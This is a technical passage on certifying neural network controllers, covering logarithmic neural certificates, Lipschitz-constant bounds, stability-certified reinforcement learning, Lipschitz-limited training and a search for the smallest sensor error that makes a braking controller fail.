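The average of V starts at 1 or less and never rises. The system therefore reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 1 − ρ, because at any higher probability those cases alone would raise the average above 1. The system also cannot avoid the target for ever, because V would then keep falling in expectation and eventually become negative. This guarantee has no time limit, unlike TLd and the bounds over 6 to 20 decisions above.

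V is itself a neural network, and a program has to check the third condition at infinitely many states. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* checks it on a grid with a safety margin. If every state in a cell is within τ of the grid point, the expected next value there has to be below the lowest V in the cell by more than τK, where

K = L_V L_f (L_π + 1).

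L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate V, the dynamics f and the controller π. If the state changes by τ, the controller's output changes by at most L_π τ. The next state depends on both the current state and the controller's output, so it changes by at most L_f(τ + L_π τ). The value of V at the next state therefore changes by at most L_V L_f(1 + L_π)τ.

This formula is for a controller whose output is a continuous quantity, such as a force. A controller that chooses between two actions at random needs a different one, in which the constant of p appears. The expected next value is then an average over the two actions, weighted by their probabilities. It can change because each action's outcome changes or because the weights do:

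K = L_V (L_f + g L_p).

L_p is the Lipschitz constant of p, g is the largest distance between the states that the two actions lead to, and L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the motion for a fixed action. For the braking controller, L_f is 1.1 and g is 0.2 in the maximum norm. The exact L_p of 0.786 gives K = 1.26 L_V, and the interval bound of 1.25 gives K = 1.35 L_V. The interval bound overestimates L_p by 59 percent but raises K by only 7 percent, because one braking decision changes the next state only a little. Any percentage error in L_V produces the same percentage error in K.

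Suppose L_V is 1 and V falls by 0.05 in expectation at every grid point, ignoring the variation of V within a cell. With K = 1.26, the check succeeds if τ is just under 0.04. If the computed bound on L_V is ten times too large, the check on the same grid requires V to fall by about 0.5, so it fails even though V is a valid certificate. Making the grid ten times finer would let the check succeed, but that takes 100 times as many cells in two dimensions and a million times as many in six.

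A high target probability also forces L_V itself up. V has to rise from at most 1 at the start states to at least 1/(1 − ρ) at the unsafe ones. If these sets are one unit apart and ρ is 0.9999, L_V is at least 9,999, however well the program computes it. The logarithmic form trains a network W to play the part of log V. W only has to rise from 0 to log(1/(1 − ρ)), which is 9.2 for ρ = 0.9999 and 13.8 for ρ = 0.999999. Its third condition becomes

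log E[exp(W at the next state)] ≤ W at the present state − ε.

This condition is harder to meet than the corresponding condition on the expected value of W, because by Jensen's inequality its left-hand side is never smaller than that expected value. The paper cites the inequality but describes the condition as easier to meet. The grid check still benefits, since subtracting a margin from W shrinks V by a percentage instead of a fixed amount.

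The second improvement is a tighter bound on the networks' Lipschitz constants. The researchers measure distances in the 1-norm, under which a layer's norm is the largest column sum of its absolute weights. In the braking controller, both column sums in the first layer are 2 and the largest output weight is 2, so the product is 4. This calculation counts both hidden units equally, although the second has half the output weight of the first. Counting the second unit half as much reduces the first layer's column sums to 1.5, and the product becomes 1.5 × 2 = 3. This is the exact 1-norm constant of z, since its steepest gradient in the box is (1, 3).

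A backward pass through the layers finds the best weights for any network. The researchers combine them with the identity ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, which lets them multiply some neighbouring weight matrices before taking norms, so that opposing weights cancel. In their small example, the plain product gives a bound of 10, weighting lowers it to 6, and the combination gives 4, which is exact. On the final networks in their experiments, the calculation took 0.2 seconds. LipBaB took 0.5 seconds to find its first bound, which was 40 percent larger on average, and usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better bound than theirs.

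They tested both improvements in a loop that trains a certificate, checks it, and returns the states where it failed to the training program. The average times at the highest probability each method could prove were:

| Problem | Both improvements | Logarithmic form only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9999%, 42 s | 99.9999%, 51 s | 99.9%, 699 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 99.9999%, 175 s | 99%, 668 s | none |
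| Pendulum | 99.9999%, 137 s | 99.9999%, 218 s | 80%, 721 s |
| Collision avoidance | 99.9999%, 137 s | 99.9999%, 227 s | 80%, 252 s |

The tested probabilities ranged from 80 to 99.9999 percent, so the method may be able to prove higher probabilities than the table shows. Most of the gain comes from the logarithmic form, but the harder layout needed both improvements. All four problems have two-dimensional states. With three dimensions, the method proved 99.9999 percent on one problem and 99.99 percent on another. With four dimensions, it reached 99.99 percent within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

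The loop also retrains the controller while it searches for a certificate, so the proofs apply to the retrained controller. An engineer who must certify a finished controller without changing it could not count on the same success.

### Gradient limits as a stability condition

For a controller with a continuous output, a bound on its gradient can be enough to prove that the whole system is stable. Suppose the state x changes at the rate −x + u, where u = π(x) is the controller's output and π(0) = 0. Without control, x decays to zero. If the slope of π never exceeds 0.9, u can cancel at most 90 percent of this decay, so x still returns to zero. If π(x) = 2x, however, any nonzero x grows without limit.

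In *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, Jin and Lavaei (2018) extend this idea to systems with many inputs and outputs. They call a system stable if the total energy of its output is at most a fixed multiple of the energy of the disturbances. They start with a system that is stable without the neural controller, or already stabilized by a simple controller, and set lower and upper limits on every partial derivative of the neural controller. They then use a semidefinite program to search for a proof that every controller within these limits keeps the system stable. The proof does not involve the network's weights, so it remains valid while the network learns, as long as the partial derivatives stay within the limits.

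The largest constant that the program could certify depended on how much it knew about the controller:

| Information about the controller | Aircraft formation | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which measurements each local controller receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the signs of some partial derivatives | 2.5 | 1.1 |

A steep response can be harmless if its slope has the right sign. In the one-dimensional example, π(x) = −10x has a Lipschitz constant of 10, but its negative slope only makes x return to zero faster.

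The last row rests on weaker evidence than the other two. Jin and Lavaei took the signs from partial derivatives observed during training. Those derivatives were sampled at individual points, so the certificate is sound only if a bounding method, such as the interval method, proves the signs over the whole operating region.

The gradient limits reduced performance only slightly. Compared with the simple controller, the neural controllers that stayed within them lowered the control cost from 58.3 to 41.0 for aircraft formation and from 50.8 to 23.9 for grid frequency regulation. Without the limits, the grid controller performed slightly better at first, but its performance began to deteriorate after about 500 rounds of learning. It eventually lost all its gains and destabilised the grid while its Lipschitz constant kept growing.

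This kind of certificate does not cover the braking controller, because its action jumps between braking and coasting. If the vehicle instead applied a braking force proportional to p(brake), the force would have a finite gradient, which the Lipschitz constant of p would bound directly.

### Training for a small constant

If a finished network's constant is too large for any of these proofs, a developer can train a new network with a smaller constant. Jin and Lavaei scale down the weights whenever the product of the layer norms exceeds the certified limit. Wu and colleagues instead use a penalty in behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy an expert's recorded actions. They give each layer its own trainable norm and apply the penalty only while the product of these norms is above a target.

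They trained controllers for three simulated walking robots, which have continuous outputs, and for CartPole, where softmax chooses between two pushes. They then added sensor noise of three kinds: random noise, noise from a second network trained to change the controller's action, and noise chosen to lower the expected reward. The last column gives the average reward under whichever kind did the most damage:

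| Task | Target constant | Noise size | Reward without noise, ordinary → limited | Reward under worst noise, ordinary → limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 0.03 | 3,340 → 3,330 | 889 → 1,094 |
| Walker2D | 30 | 0.03 | 4,378 → 4,370 | 1,394 → 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 0.03 | 5,399 → 5,313 | 2,348 → 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 0.10 | 483 → 473 | 186 → 207 |

The limit reduced the noise-free reward by at most about 2 percent and raised the reward under the worst noise by between 11 and 63 percent. Each method had only four training runs per task, and rewards varied widely between episodes. The targets differ from task to task. Wu and colleagues found that too low a target reduces noise-free performance, while too high a target has no effect.

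The theory does not guarantee the gains measured on CartPole. For a softmax policy with m actions, the paper multiplies the network's constant by m²/2 to bound the total variation distance between action distributions. With two actions and a constant of 10, noise of 0.1 gives a bound of 2, although this distance cannot exceed 1. The lemma of Akbaş and colleagues shows that a factor of 1/2 is enough for any number of actions, which lowers the bound to 0.5. Even with this lower bound, a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the theorem allows a loss of 5,000, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100.

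A controller can also have a small constant because its action probabilities are nearly equal. Multiplying the braking controller's logits by 0.1, as in the temperature example, lowers TLd for 50 steps from 0.39 to 0.05 but raises the bound on the probability of coasting twice from 0.072 to 0.226. The controller becomes less sensitive to sensor errors but brakes less reliably, so a developer who penalises the constant also has to check the failure probability.

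Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build the limit into the network. Each hidden layer has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 1 whatever its trainable parameters are, and a fixed factor sets the constant of the whole network. They train two such networks together, a controller with a continuous output and a control Lyapunov function, which is a certificate that is positive away from a resting state and has to decrease as the system moves. The proof allows for disturbances of limited size, so it guarantees only that the system ends up near the resting state.

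The preset constant makes the proof faster because it gives explicit limits on the certificate's second and third derivatives. A program can then approximate the certificate in each cell by a Taylor polynomial with a known maximum error. A first-order Lipschitz bound does not account for this curvature, so it needs smaller cells for the same accuracy. The certificate must be smooth, so it cannot use ReLU, though the controller can. The paper tests the approach on six simulated systems, including a cart-pole, a planar quadrotor and a robot arm.

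The researchers accept that networks with a preset constant can represent fewer functions. They argue that this matters little for the certificate, because multiplying a Lyapunov function by a small enough positive number brings its constant below any limit and leaves the function valid. But this scaling does not make a grid check easier, since it shrinks the required decrease and the constant by the same factor. Scaling the controller would change its action, so a low limit can exclude controllers that the task needs. The researchers suggest a larger limit in that case.

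### Searching for the smallest harmful sensor error

The methods so far limit a controller's sensitivity and use that limit to derive what must be safe. For a controller that picks its action by a fixed rule, an engineer can instead search for the smallest sensor error that causes a failure. If the vehicle's motion is known and not random, each sequence of actions from a given start leads to one trajectory. A sensor error can therefore change the trajectory only if it changes at least one of the controller's actions.

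The search goes through the action sequences that end in failure. At each state along such a sequence, it computes the smallest reading error that would make the controller choose the required action, which is zero if the controller would choose it anyway. Forcing the whole sequence requires the largest of these errors, and the search returns the smallest such value over all failing sequences.

Take the braking controller with the rule that it brakes when p(brake) exceeds 0.7, which means that z exceeds 0.847. Lowering both readings by r lowers z by 4r, and no other error of size r lowers it further, so the error needed to make the vehicle coast is (z − 0.847)/4. Suppose the vehicle starts at the centre, makes three decisions and fails if it coasts twice in a row:

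| Sequence | Errors needed at each decision | Error that forces the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| coast, coast, either action | 0.538, 0.588, none | 0.588 |
| brake, coast, coast | none, 0.478, 0.518 | 0.518 |

The smallest harmful error is 0.518. A one-step certificate at the centre proves that no error below 0.538 can flip the first decision, but an error of 0.52 still causes the failure by flipping the next two, when the vehicle is slower and z is closer to the threshold.

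Lipschitz constants can speed up this search. In a large network, finding the smallest error that flips a decision takes a mixed-integer program at every state. Dividing z's distance from the threshold by a sound Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on that error with one evaluation of the network. The readings here can fall outside the box, so the constant has to be global. Using the product of the layer norms, 6, we can prove that no error below 0.345 causes the failure. The search can discard any partial sequence whose lower bound exceeds the error of a known failure, and run the exact calculation only on the rest.

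The number of sequences doubles with each decision, so the search can handle long horizons only if it discards most sequences early. If the starting state is uncertain or disturbances are random, each trajectory becomes a set of possible ones, and the search then needs groups of states like those Bacci and Parker use. The search also doesn't carry over directly to a controller that chooses its actions at random, because that controller can coast twice without any sensor error. Where the search applies, it produces the exact readings that lead to the failure, which an engineer can replay in a simulator.
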